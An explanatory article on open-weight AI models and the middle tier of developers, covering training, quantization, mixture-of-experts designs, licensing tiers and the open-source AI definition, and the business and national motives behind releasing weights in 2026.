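# Open-weight models and the middle tier of AI developers

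## What is an open-weight model, and what is the middle tier?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. A closed model's weights stay on its owner's servers, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, and since 2023 these have almost always been closed. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the middle tier, the developers whose models are somewhat less capable than those at the frontier.

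### Training and fine-tuning

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It does this by combining the preceding tokens with its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, over many layers. Before training, the weights are random, and so its predictions are too. The training software compares the model's prediction for a piece of real text with the token that actually comes next, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions badly.

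Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or one company's own program code. It works in much the same way as the earlier training but costs far less, particularly when the user leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small add-on to them. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. For example, Under30CEO's *Open Weight Models Get a Big Test With Reflection's Beam* (2026) reports, using the company's own figures, that Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of text. Beam then went through four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia chips, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The resulting model is a set of files holding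 501 billion numbers.

### What it takes to run a model

Those files do nothing by themselves. A user also needs software that carries out the calculation, which is free (vLLM and SGLang are two common programs), and enough fast memory to hold the weights, which is not. The memory needed for the weights is simple to work out:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. At that size, a model with 35 billion weights takes 35 × 16 ÷ 8 = 70 gigabytes, more than any consumer graphics card holds. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte card, leaving a few gigabytes for the text it is processing.

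Quantization rounds weights so they can be stored in fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and keeps a scale factor for each block, which adds a little to the 17.5 gigabytes. Rounding can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the method. Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 2,200 gigabytes at 16 bits and 550 at 4. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the 16-bit version needs 16 graphics processors (GPUs), the 8-bit version needs eight, and the 4-bit version, which Amazon made the default, needs four.

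Ergo is also a mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Each layer of Ergo has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one more that handles every token. As a result, only 55 billion of the 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, are active for each token. This proportion is typical. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* gives 23 billion active parameters out of 501 billion for Beam, and 40 billion out of about 744 billion for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

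The design reduces arithmetic, and with it time and electricity, but not memory, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token and all of them have to stay loaded. A model can therefore be cheap per token for a company with a rack of GPUs but too large for someone with one GPU to run.

Both techniques spread as models grew. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The average size of a downloaded model rose 17-fold, use of quantization rose fivefold and use of mixture-of-experts designs rose sevenfold. Small models have improved too. According to the summaries in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, the research organisation found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer GPU match frontier performance within a year.

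### What a download allows that an API does not

An API user sends text to the owner's servers and gets an answer back. The owner sets the price, can keep records of the exchange, and can alter or retire the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, keep the same version for as long as they like, and fine-tune it on their own data without sending that data to anyone else. They can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes, which is how researchers study what a model has learned, and share a modified copy if the licence permits. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall a copy once it has been downloaded.

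Businesses seem to care mostly about control and confidentiality. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo's weights because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* describes a sales pitch based on "context exhaust", meaning the prompts, code and data that a company sends to an outside provider and that the provider could learn from.

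An API can partly meet these needs. Some owners of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon promises to keep no prompts or outputs when customers use Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service for models. But a provider can change its terms of service. A company that hosts Ergo itself avoids this dependence but pays for the servers, whereas Bedrock charges $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written.

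### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers a range of practices, and the word has been useful in marketing. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a non-binding vocabulary of four tiers. The scale, with API access at the bottom, is as follows.

**API only.** The developer publishes no weights. Amazon's Nova models, which predate Ergo, work this way.

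**Weights under a restrictive licence.** Anyone can download the model, but the licence limits who may use it or for what. The G7 calls this tier "Weights Available AI", and it includes Amazon's Ergo. According to International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*, the licence allows commercial use, fine-tuning and redistribution, subject to Amazon's acceptable-use rules, but a company needs a separate agreement if it sells access to AI models and its group earns more than $20 million a year.

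**Weights under a permissive licence** usually carry one of two old software licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. Both allow any use, including commercial use and resale. MIT requires little more than keeping the copyright notice on copies. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they change, and grants them rights to the contributors' patents. Beam is released under Apache 2.0. The G7 ministers reserve the term "Open Weights AI" for this tier.

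In the **weights with code and data** tier, the developer also publishes the training code and either the training data or a description good enough to rebuild the data. The G7 text splits this tier into "Open Source AI with Open Data", where the full dataset is public, and "Open Source AI", where the developer describes any data it legally or technically cannot share. Both can be called fully open models.

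Everyday usage is looser than the G7 scheme. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", and nearly all the press coverage calls it open-weight, although in G7 terms it only has weights available. The loose sense is more useful for most purposes, because open-weight models differ from closed ones in that people can download them. The licence matters very little to a student or a criminal, though it matters a great deal to a cloud company that wants to resell Ergo.

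### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The strictest widely known standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licences. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition dates from October 2024. An open-source AI system, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, is one that anybody may use for any purpose, study, modify and share, without asking permission. Because nobody can exercise those freedoms without the right materials, the definition also requires the developer to release three things:

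- the parameters;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third requirement does not always require the developer to release the full dataset. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. The developer must share data that it may legally redistribute. It must say where to get public data that others can inspect and data that others can obtain or buy. It must describe data that nobody may share, such as medical records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

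Few models meet the definition. When volunteers tested models against it, those that passed were Pythia from the non-profit group EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2 from Meta, Grok from X, Phi-2 from Microsoft and Mixtral from the French company Mistral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

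More recent checks had worse results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none published the data recipe the definition requires. (Confusingly, Mozilla prints this result beside the ten points of the older definition for software, which contain no such requirement.) The analyst firm RedMonk applied the G7 tiers to 40 downloadable models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) and placed half under Weights Available, half under Open Weights, and none higher. Some came fairly close to a higher tier. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published code for reinforcement learning but not for all of training, and IBM had documented its methods in detail without releasing the code.

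Both samples consist of prominent models, and RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because it judged them uncompetitive. Fully open models do exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium in its introduction for releasing one, but most companies would not consider using them.

People disagree about whether this is a failing of the models or of the definition. Some object that the definition is too lax, since nobody can reproduce a model when some of its data are missing. Others answer that the datasets are enormous and that nobody has clear rights to everything in them. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, warns that a single strict definition may give developers less reason to release anything.

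The Open Source Initiative makes a good case that outsiders cannot rebuild a model or trace a bias to its source from the weights alone. Its case on modification is weaker. In an article on open weights, it argues that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". But in its answers on the definition, it concedes that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model, and Longpre and colleagues found a layer of developers whose main work is adapting and compressing other people's weights.

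### A short history

Open weights are older than chatbots. Hugging Face's library began in 2019 with versions of Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads (Longpre et al.). These models were small, averaging 217 million parameters. Most sorted or compared text and images, and few generated text. OpenAI then kept its main language models closed, but Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, with its weights and the code to run it, under terms that ruled out commercial use (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*).

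In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Epoch AI judged at the time that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*.

The leading open models in 2026 were large Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5 series and the Kimi K3 series from the start-up Moonshot AI. By Mozilla's count, on 1 September closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and open models held the next four. American companies released their own open models in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October, and Reflection released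 Beam a day later. According to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, neither matched the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, even by the companies' own scores. Ergo followed on 1 December.

### The middle tier

A middle-tier developer trains its own general-purpose models but has none at the frontier. The definition is based only on the models because company size predicts very little.

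The middle tier includes companies as different in size as Reflection and Amazon. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024, and a funding round in 2025 valued it at $8 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Amazon's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $201.9 billion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), so it takes in $8 billion about every four days. On software-engineering tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8, while Amazon's Ergo scored 65.4 and Beam scored 26.4. Amazon designed and ran the test, so any bias should favour Ergo, but Ergo still trails both closed models by at least 15 points.

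Richer developers within the tier don't always have higher-scoring models either. Moonshot's latest funding round valued it at $50 billion, a small fraction of Amazon's value, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 38 for Amazon's Ergo.

A developer is at the frontier when its best model keeps up with the leading models across many tests, since a single benchmark can be misleading. Amazon reports that on DeepSWE, a public coding test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 and Amazon's own Ergo scores 74.2, both above Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). In the same set of results, Astra scores 67.9 on Terminal-Bench Science, while Kimi scores 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon was therefore at the frontier in early December 2026.

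"Middle tier" and "open" mean different things. OpenAI is a frontier developer that has released open weights, though not those of its best models. Amazon was in the middle tier with its closed Nova models before it published any weights.

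## Who releases open-weight models, and why?

Training a large model is expensive, and a developer that publishes the weights lets anyone, including competitors, use the model for free. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at AI2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has claimed that very few businesses have a monetary reason to do this. Even so, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open-weight releases, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026.

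Brand and Lambert point out in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* (2026) that those organisations want different things. Start-ups hope that people who discover a model through its free weights will later buy access to it. Chip makers and cloud companies want people to run more models on their hardware. Some developers of strong closed models also publish the weights of weaker ones, and some countries want a model that no foreign company can take away. Product companies such as JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and Photoroom, which makes a photo editor, train small specialised models for their own products. Publishing the weights costs them little because customers pay for the product.

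| Developer | Model | Parameters in billions (active, where known) | Licence | Weights released, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 (104) | its own | 4 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | about 743 | its own | 4 September |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 (18) | MIT | 26 August |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 304 | MIT | 31 August |
| Cohere | Command A+ | 218 (25) | Apache 2.0 | May |
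| Reflection AI | Beam | 501 (23) | Apache 2.0 | 16 October |
| Amazon | Ergo | 1,100 (55) | its own | 1 December |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 | its own | 26 August |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview | 770 | Apache 2.0 | 28 August |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 (55) | OpenMDW | by late June |
| Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi | K2-Horizon | 375 (23) | Apache 2.0 | 4 September |
| Trillion Labs, South Korea | Gravity-30B-A5B | 30 (5) | Apache 2.0 | 30 August |

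### Start-ups that sell access to their models

A start-up that depends on API sales seems to have the most to lose from releasing its weights. Suppose it spends $200 million on training a model and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. To recover the training cost, it must charge $2 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. If it releases the weights, any other company can download them and sell the same model without charging the extra $2.

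Start-ups publish their weights anyway because an unknown developer's more urgent problem is finding users. In TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, from July 2025, Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran said that open licensing, cheap API access and optional self-hosting would help Moonshot attract developers around the world. A bank that would never send documents to a young company in Beijing can still test that company's model on the bank's own machines. Building on the model is also less risky, because the bank keeps the weights if the developer goes bankrupt or doubles its prices.

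Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a company profile for investors, estimates that Moonshot spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024. Its Kimi chatbot reached more than 20 million monthly users, then lost 55% of them by the end of 2025 as DeepSeek gained users. Moonshot cut its advertising and in July 2025 released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that other companies could host and adapt. In February 2026, TechNode's *Kimi's Moonshot AI sees revenue surge, secures over $700 million* reported that Moonshot was earning more abroad than in China, and that its K2.5 model had brought in more in 20 days than the company earned in 2025.

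Publishing can also help a start-up recruit, because researchers can judge its work before they apply. Brand and Lambert call Zyphra, an American start-up that trains on AMD's chips, "some sort of insider tip" among researchers because of the unusual designs in its technical reports. Its current models include a preview of ZAYA1 with 74 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active.

Developers also borrow from each other. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a form of mixture of experts called LatentMoE, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a few weeks later, uses a version that Moonshot calls Stable LatentMoE. Gordon (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that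 Chinese developers gain more from sharing than American ones, because they share openly and build directly on one another's work. In Silicon Valley, he writes, people pass on technical secrets by chatting with friends after work.

Several Western start-ups became more open during 2026. Poolside released its flagship, Laguna M.1, under Apache 2.0 and announced that open weights were now its default. Cohere, a Canadian company, also released Command A+ under Apache 2.0. Its licence for earlier models in the series had ruled out commercial use. Command A+ is small enough to run on a single Nvidia B200 chip at 4 bits per weight. Arcee, an American company, and Mistral, the French maker of Mistral Large 4, are also trying to train models near the frontier.

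Most of these companies will struggle to find users. Lambert counts four substantial providers of closed models but describes the open market as far more crowded, with adoption concentrated on very few models. Companies that use an open model often set it up once and never replace it, so a new model has to be much better than one that already works. He expects many small and mid-sized developers to retreat to a niche or find another business plan. The field had not shrunk much by early December 2026. Meta had returned to it in August, Reflection had joined in October and Amazon had just followed. However, Lambert's prediction was for "the coming months or years".

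The most successful start-ups have substantial sales. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) gives annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, for three of them in August 2026. Z.ai had reached $1.6 billion, Moonshot just over $1 billion and MiniMax $800 million. Their combined $3.4 billion is about 3% of the $105 billion the article gives for Anthropic and OpenAI together. However, Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, noted that investors were bidding up Moonshot "even as open-weight AI loses money".

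### Kimi K3

Moonshot's finances are unusually well documented for a private company. They show how a start-up can profit from a model that anyone can download, and how much this depends on the licence. The company launched Kimi K3 through its own apps and API on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 was weaker overall than the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

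Very few people can run K3. Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which by the formula in the previous section take up 2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 gigabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and scale factors account for some of the difference. Dell's copy of the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible. Such a server has eight chips with about 2,300 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and a fair amount of text, and costs several hundred thousand dollars.

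One server would also run K3 inefficiently. For each token, the router picks 16 of the model's 896 experts, so when a server processes 560 tokens at once, each expert gets ten on average. A chip has to read an expert's weights from memory before using it, and this takes about as long for one token as for ten. The cost per token therefore falls as more people use the model at once, and an operator needs many users and more chips to run K3 cheaply. Sacra reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

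At an assumed rent of $5 an hour each, those 64 chips would cost a company $7,680 a day. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens written, so the same money would buy 512 million tokens of output through its API, or somewhat fewer after counting the $3 per million it charges for tokens read. Few companies generate that much text in a day, and those that generate less would save money by using the API.

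Most users therefore pay somebody to run K3 for them, and Moonshot competes for their business with companies that did not pay to train the model. Willison found that on the day the weights came out, seven hosts were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and that most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did, although one would normally expect them to undercut Moonshot.

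The licence may be part of the reason. If a company sells access to models and its group earns more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. A company that runs K3 for its own staff or builds it into a feature of another product needs no such agreement. Moonshot therefore charges only the large hosts that could take its API customers.

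In August, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three cloud companies' revenue from K3. At 30%, a host charging $15 per million tokens would pay Moonshot $4.50 and have $10.50 left for servers and profit, leaving little room for a discount. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms, but its talks with the three large companies were at an early stage. The companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see the data or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Reuters' sources were not certain there would be a deal, and Sacra's later profile still describes the 30% as a negotiating position.

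Moonshot also sells subscriptions, at $19 to $199 a month outside China, and sends engineers to help large customers set up its models. According to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation* (2026), Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March and $200 million in April. It rose from $300 million in June, the last full month before K3, to over $1 billion in August.

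Much of Moonshot's growth after it launched K3 came before anyone could download the model, so it is weak evidence that publishing K3 paid off. Financial Express' *Kimi K3 boom puts Moonshot AI on track for $50 billion IPO* reported, before the weights were available, that Moonshot's daily revenue had risen at least sixfold. Within 48 hours of the launch, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of computing capacity. A closed model of the same quality and price might have sold just as well, at least at first. But Moonshot's earlier open releases had built up its following among developers, and K3 might have attracted less attention if Moonshot had not promised to publish it.

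Releasing weights may also benefit Moonshot more directly, by letting it earn money from customers it lacks the capacity to serve. US export controls bar Chinese developers from the most advanced chips, so Moonshot cannot easily add servers when a model becomes popular. If the customers it turns away go to an American host that has signed an agreement with it, Moonshot can earn up to 30% of the sale without supplying any chips.

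This gives Moonshot a monetary reason to publish, and to that extent Lambert's claim is too strong. However, Moonshot would lose most of the benefit under a licence like MIT, because the American host could then keep all the money. The hosting revenue depends on a licence that lets other companies run K3 but requires large ones to pay Moonshot if they sell it.

By the autumn, according to Sacra, newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had overtaken K3 on benchmarks. Moonshot responded with K3.1 Pro, which has the same number of parameters but costs a third less, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The output price is still four times the $2.50 Moonshot charged for K2 in July 2025. Investors seem confident that Moonshot can keep selling. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports a $50 billion valuation, about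 50 times the company's annualised revenue in August.

### Licences and promises

Moonshot's licence became stricter as its models improved. Kimi K2's licence added one condition to the MIT licence: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3 added the separate agreement for large hosts. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro has both conditions.

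Other developers have also written their own licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT on 26 August, but nine days later it released the larger GLM-5.3 under its own licence. The smaller model scored only 2.4 points lower on the Artificial Analysis index, so Z.ai left a good substitute available on permissive terms. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under its Qwen Community License. Amazon's licence for Ergo sets the same $20 million threshold for companies that sell access to models as Moonshot's licence for K3. Amazon is one of the companies from which Moonshot has been trying to collect payment.

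Cohere, Poolside and Nvidia have moved towards more permissive licences. Nvidia replaced its custom licence with OpenMDW, a permissive licence for models and their data. Brand and Lambert prefer OpenMDW even to MIT and Apache 2.0, which they regard as software licences that do not properly cover weights.

The difference probably reflects bargaining power. A developer can ask for a share of the revenue if a large host is keen to offer its model, but a little-known developer that asked would drive the host to another model. DeepSeek does not fit this pattern, because it is famous and still uses the MIT license. Its low prices may protect it instead, since other hosts would find it hard to charge much less. Gordon puts the price of DeepSeek V4's output at $0.87 per million tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $15 for K3.

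A related worry is that a developer will gain publicity by promising weights it never releases. Moonshot kept its promises in 2026. It published K3's weights on the date it had given, along with part of the software it uses to run the model, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes. K3.1 Pro appeared on the API on 23 October, and its weights followed on schedule on 4 November. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models indefinitely for more safety tests, but it released them the following month.

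Moonshot said it used the interval before releasing K3's weights to work out technical details with hosts and open-source software maintainers. The delay also helps Moonshot commercially, whether or not the company intends it to. Nobody could download the weights and set up a competing service for the first 11 days with K3 and the first 12 with K3.1 Pro, when public interest was greatest.

### Selling chips and cloud services

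Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that sells one can therefore profit by making the other cheap or free.

Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it benefits when people have more and better models to run. Brand and Lambert give this as its reason for publishing the Nemotron series, including most of the training data. Nvidia does not need to stop other companies from hosting Nemotron 3 Ultra, because a host that needs more capacity will probably buy more Nvidia chips. Some users will run the model on other companies' chips and pay Nvidia nothing, but Nvidia still gains more than anyone else because of its large market share. Nvidia has perhaps the most obvious financial reason to publish of all the developers in the table, and it is the clearest exception to Lambert's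 claim.

Amazon has a similar motive. It rents out servers, designs its own Trainium chips for them, and sells access to models through Bedrock. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) reports that a vice president of the chip division, Ron Diamant, explained the decision to release Ergo by saying that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model. Amazon launched Ergo alongside Trainium3SR, a new system that runs it at up to 2,200 tokens per second, and Jeff Bezos used the launch to say that people were overlooking Amazon's chip business.

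Amazon could have sold hosting without training its own model. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Kimi K2.5 among the models already on Bedrock. But Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president who runs Amazon's model development, said that customers wanted open weights from an American developer because they were unsure about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign models. Ergo also gives Amazon a model it can sell without owing anyone a fee if Chinese developers start charging for the right to host their best models. For example, Amazon might owe Moonshot $4.50 on $15 worth of K3 output.

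Free weights also benefit Amazon's competitors in cloud computing. Without a restriction in the licence, Microsoft could download Ergo and sell it from its own data centres. Amazon's licence therefore requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Amazon first, so most customers who want somebody else to run Ergo for them will have to rent it from Amazon. Giving away a model of Ergo's size was also a good way to show that Amazon was back after some time without a new model, a gap DeSantis admitted at the launch.

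Alibaba can earn from its own Qwen models, from hosting other companies' models in its large cloud business, and from its stake in Moonshot. Reuters reported in August that Alibaba too wanted major users of its new open model to share their revenue with it, so it does not rely only on the extra cloud business. Tencent, which also has a cloud business as well as enormous consumer apps, seems less concerned about collecting such revenue. It released the 770-billion-parameter Hy4 preview under Apache 2.0, which lets other cloud companies sell the model without paying Tencent.

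### Making a rival's product cheap

A company can also publish weights to reduce what a competitor earns. Once an open model can do a task well enough, customers have less reason to pay a high price for a closed one, which leaves the closed model's developer with less money for research. A company that makes its money elsewhere, such as Tencent, can afford to give the open model away, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling models.

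David Nicholson, an analyst at the Futurum Group, went further in TechTarget's article, suggesting that Moonshot's K2 might be a case of dumping, in which a foreign company sells below cost to take over a market. But he added that the big question was what models like K2 actually cost.

K3's pricing gives some reason to doubt this explanation, at least for the later model. If Moonshot were selling K3 for less than it cost to run, independent hosts would lose money by matching its price, yet most of the seven that Willison found on OpenRouter matched it. This suggests that $15 covers the cost of running K3, although some hosts may have accepted losses to win customers. The hosts' prices do not show whether Moonshot will recover its training costs.

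Cheap open models have not yet destroyed the market for expensive closed ones. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens from Fable 5, 57 times Gordon's price for DeepSeek V4. Lambert argues that the price of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it, but closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks. Lambert, one of the best-known advocates of open models, still pays for the best closed ones. A company that publishes weights can therefore take away a competitor's income from older tasks, but much less of its income from the newest ones.

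### Companies that publish some models and keep others closed

Many developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of smaller Qwen models but not those of its most capable ones, the Max series, so customers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's services. One of the smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is free to download. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, and fits on a consumer graphics card once quantized. Brand and Lambert describe Alibaba's open releases as a way to sell its closed models. In their account, a programmer starts with the free model, gets used to Qwen, and pays for Max when the work becomes too difficult.

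This arrangement avoids the start-ups' problem, because competitors cannot host the model that makes the most money. It works only while customers can notice a difference between the free and paid models. If another developer publishes the weights of a model as good as Qwen4-Max, Alibaba has to improve Max, cut its price or publish its weights too.

OpenAI and Google do much the same with gpt-oss and Gemma. Their open models attract developers who need to keep data on their own machines and would not have bought API access, so the companies lose few sales. Neither company publishes its best model, which already has many paying customers. Google sometimes restricts free commercial use of its smaller models too. In August 2026 it released TimesFM 3.0, a forecasting model with 330 million parameters, under a non-commercial licence.

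Meta has changed its policy on open weights more than once. For about two years its Llama models were the standard choice for anyone who wanted open weights, and Lambert recalls that researchers in the United States and China used them for experiments. But Meta didn't sell chips or cloud computing, so it earned little when other companies ran Llama. Brand and Lambert say the motives for open releases in the Llama years were unclear and "ultimately did not hold". In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. It then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August and Muse Spark Open in October.

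Meta's history supports Lambert's claim better than Moonshot's or Nvidia's does. Meta could afford to publish and its models were popular, but it stopped publishing when its priorities changed. Users had no way to make Meta train a successor to Llama, although they could keep the weights they had already downloaded. Nvidia's motive looks more durable, since it gains whenever other people run models on its chips.

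### National independence

Governments have a reason to support open models, which can make them less dependent on foreign companies. If a country's hospitals and ministries rely on a foreign company's API, that company or its government can cut them off. This risk became real in 2026, when the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brand and Lambert think the episode may persuade more governments to pay for models of their own.

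Lambert argues that open models are probably the only way for most countries to start developing AI. Few can afford to train a frontier model, but they can adapt weights that others have released or train a smaller model using published methods. If a government publishes the resulting model, local companies and universities can build on it without negotiating for access. Building on it would be harder if one state-backed company kept the weights to itself.

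The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released K2-Horizon (unrelated to Moonshot's K2) under Apache 2.0 in September. South Korea's Trillion Labs released the much smaller Gravity-30B-A5B a few days earlier. Brand and Lambert also count Cohere and Mistral among the companies that benefit from this demand. Both are private and offer buyers an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers.

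Open weights provide only part of this independence. A ministry that has downloaded a foreign model can keep running it after a dispute if it has the chips, but it still depends on the foreign developer for the next version.

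## Whose open models are used, and how is use measured?

Nobody knows how often people run open-weight models, because a company that runs one on its own servers has no reason to tell anyone. Researchers instead count a model's downloads, the modified versions people publish, and the tokens it processes on services that sell access to it. Alibaba's Qwen models are far ahead in downloads and modified versions, while DeepSeek and other Chinese makers of very large models lead in tokens processed. Closed American models still earn most of the money.

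### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Nearly all download figures come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of open language models, explains that a download there is any request for a model's files, whether by a person or a program. Programs make a great many of these requests. Software teams test their code automatically whenever they change it, and a test that needs a model may download the files again each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses but that vLLM's automatic tests download.

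Download counts can also understate use. A cloud company can download a model once and serve a million customers from that copy. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. Download counts therefore probably exaggerate the use of small models, which are convenient for testing, and understate the use of large ones, which most people use through a hosting service.

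A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. Publishing one takes some effort, so it shows more reliably than a download that somebody worked with the original. But the count depends on whether uploaders tag the parent model and on which derivatives the researcher includes. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads and leave out copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Even with these filters, they find an odd spike in June 2024, which they blame on spam. Derivative counts also miss companies that fine-tune a model for their own use, since these companies usually publish nothing.

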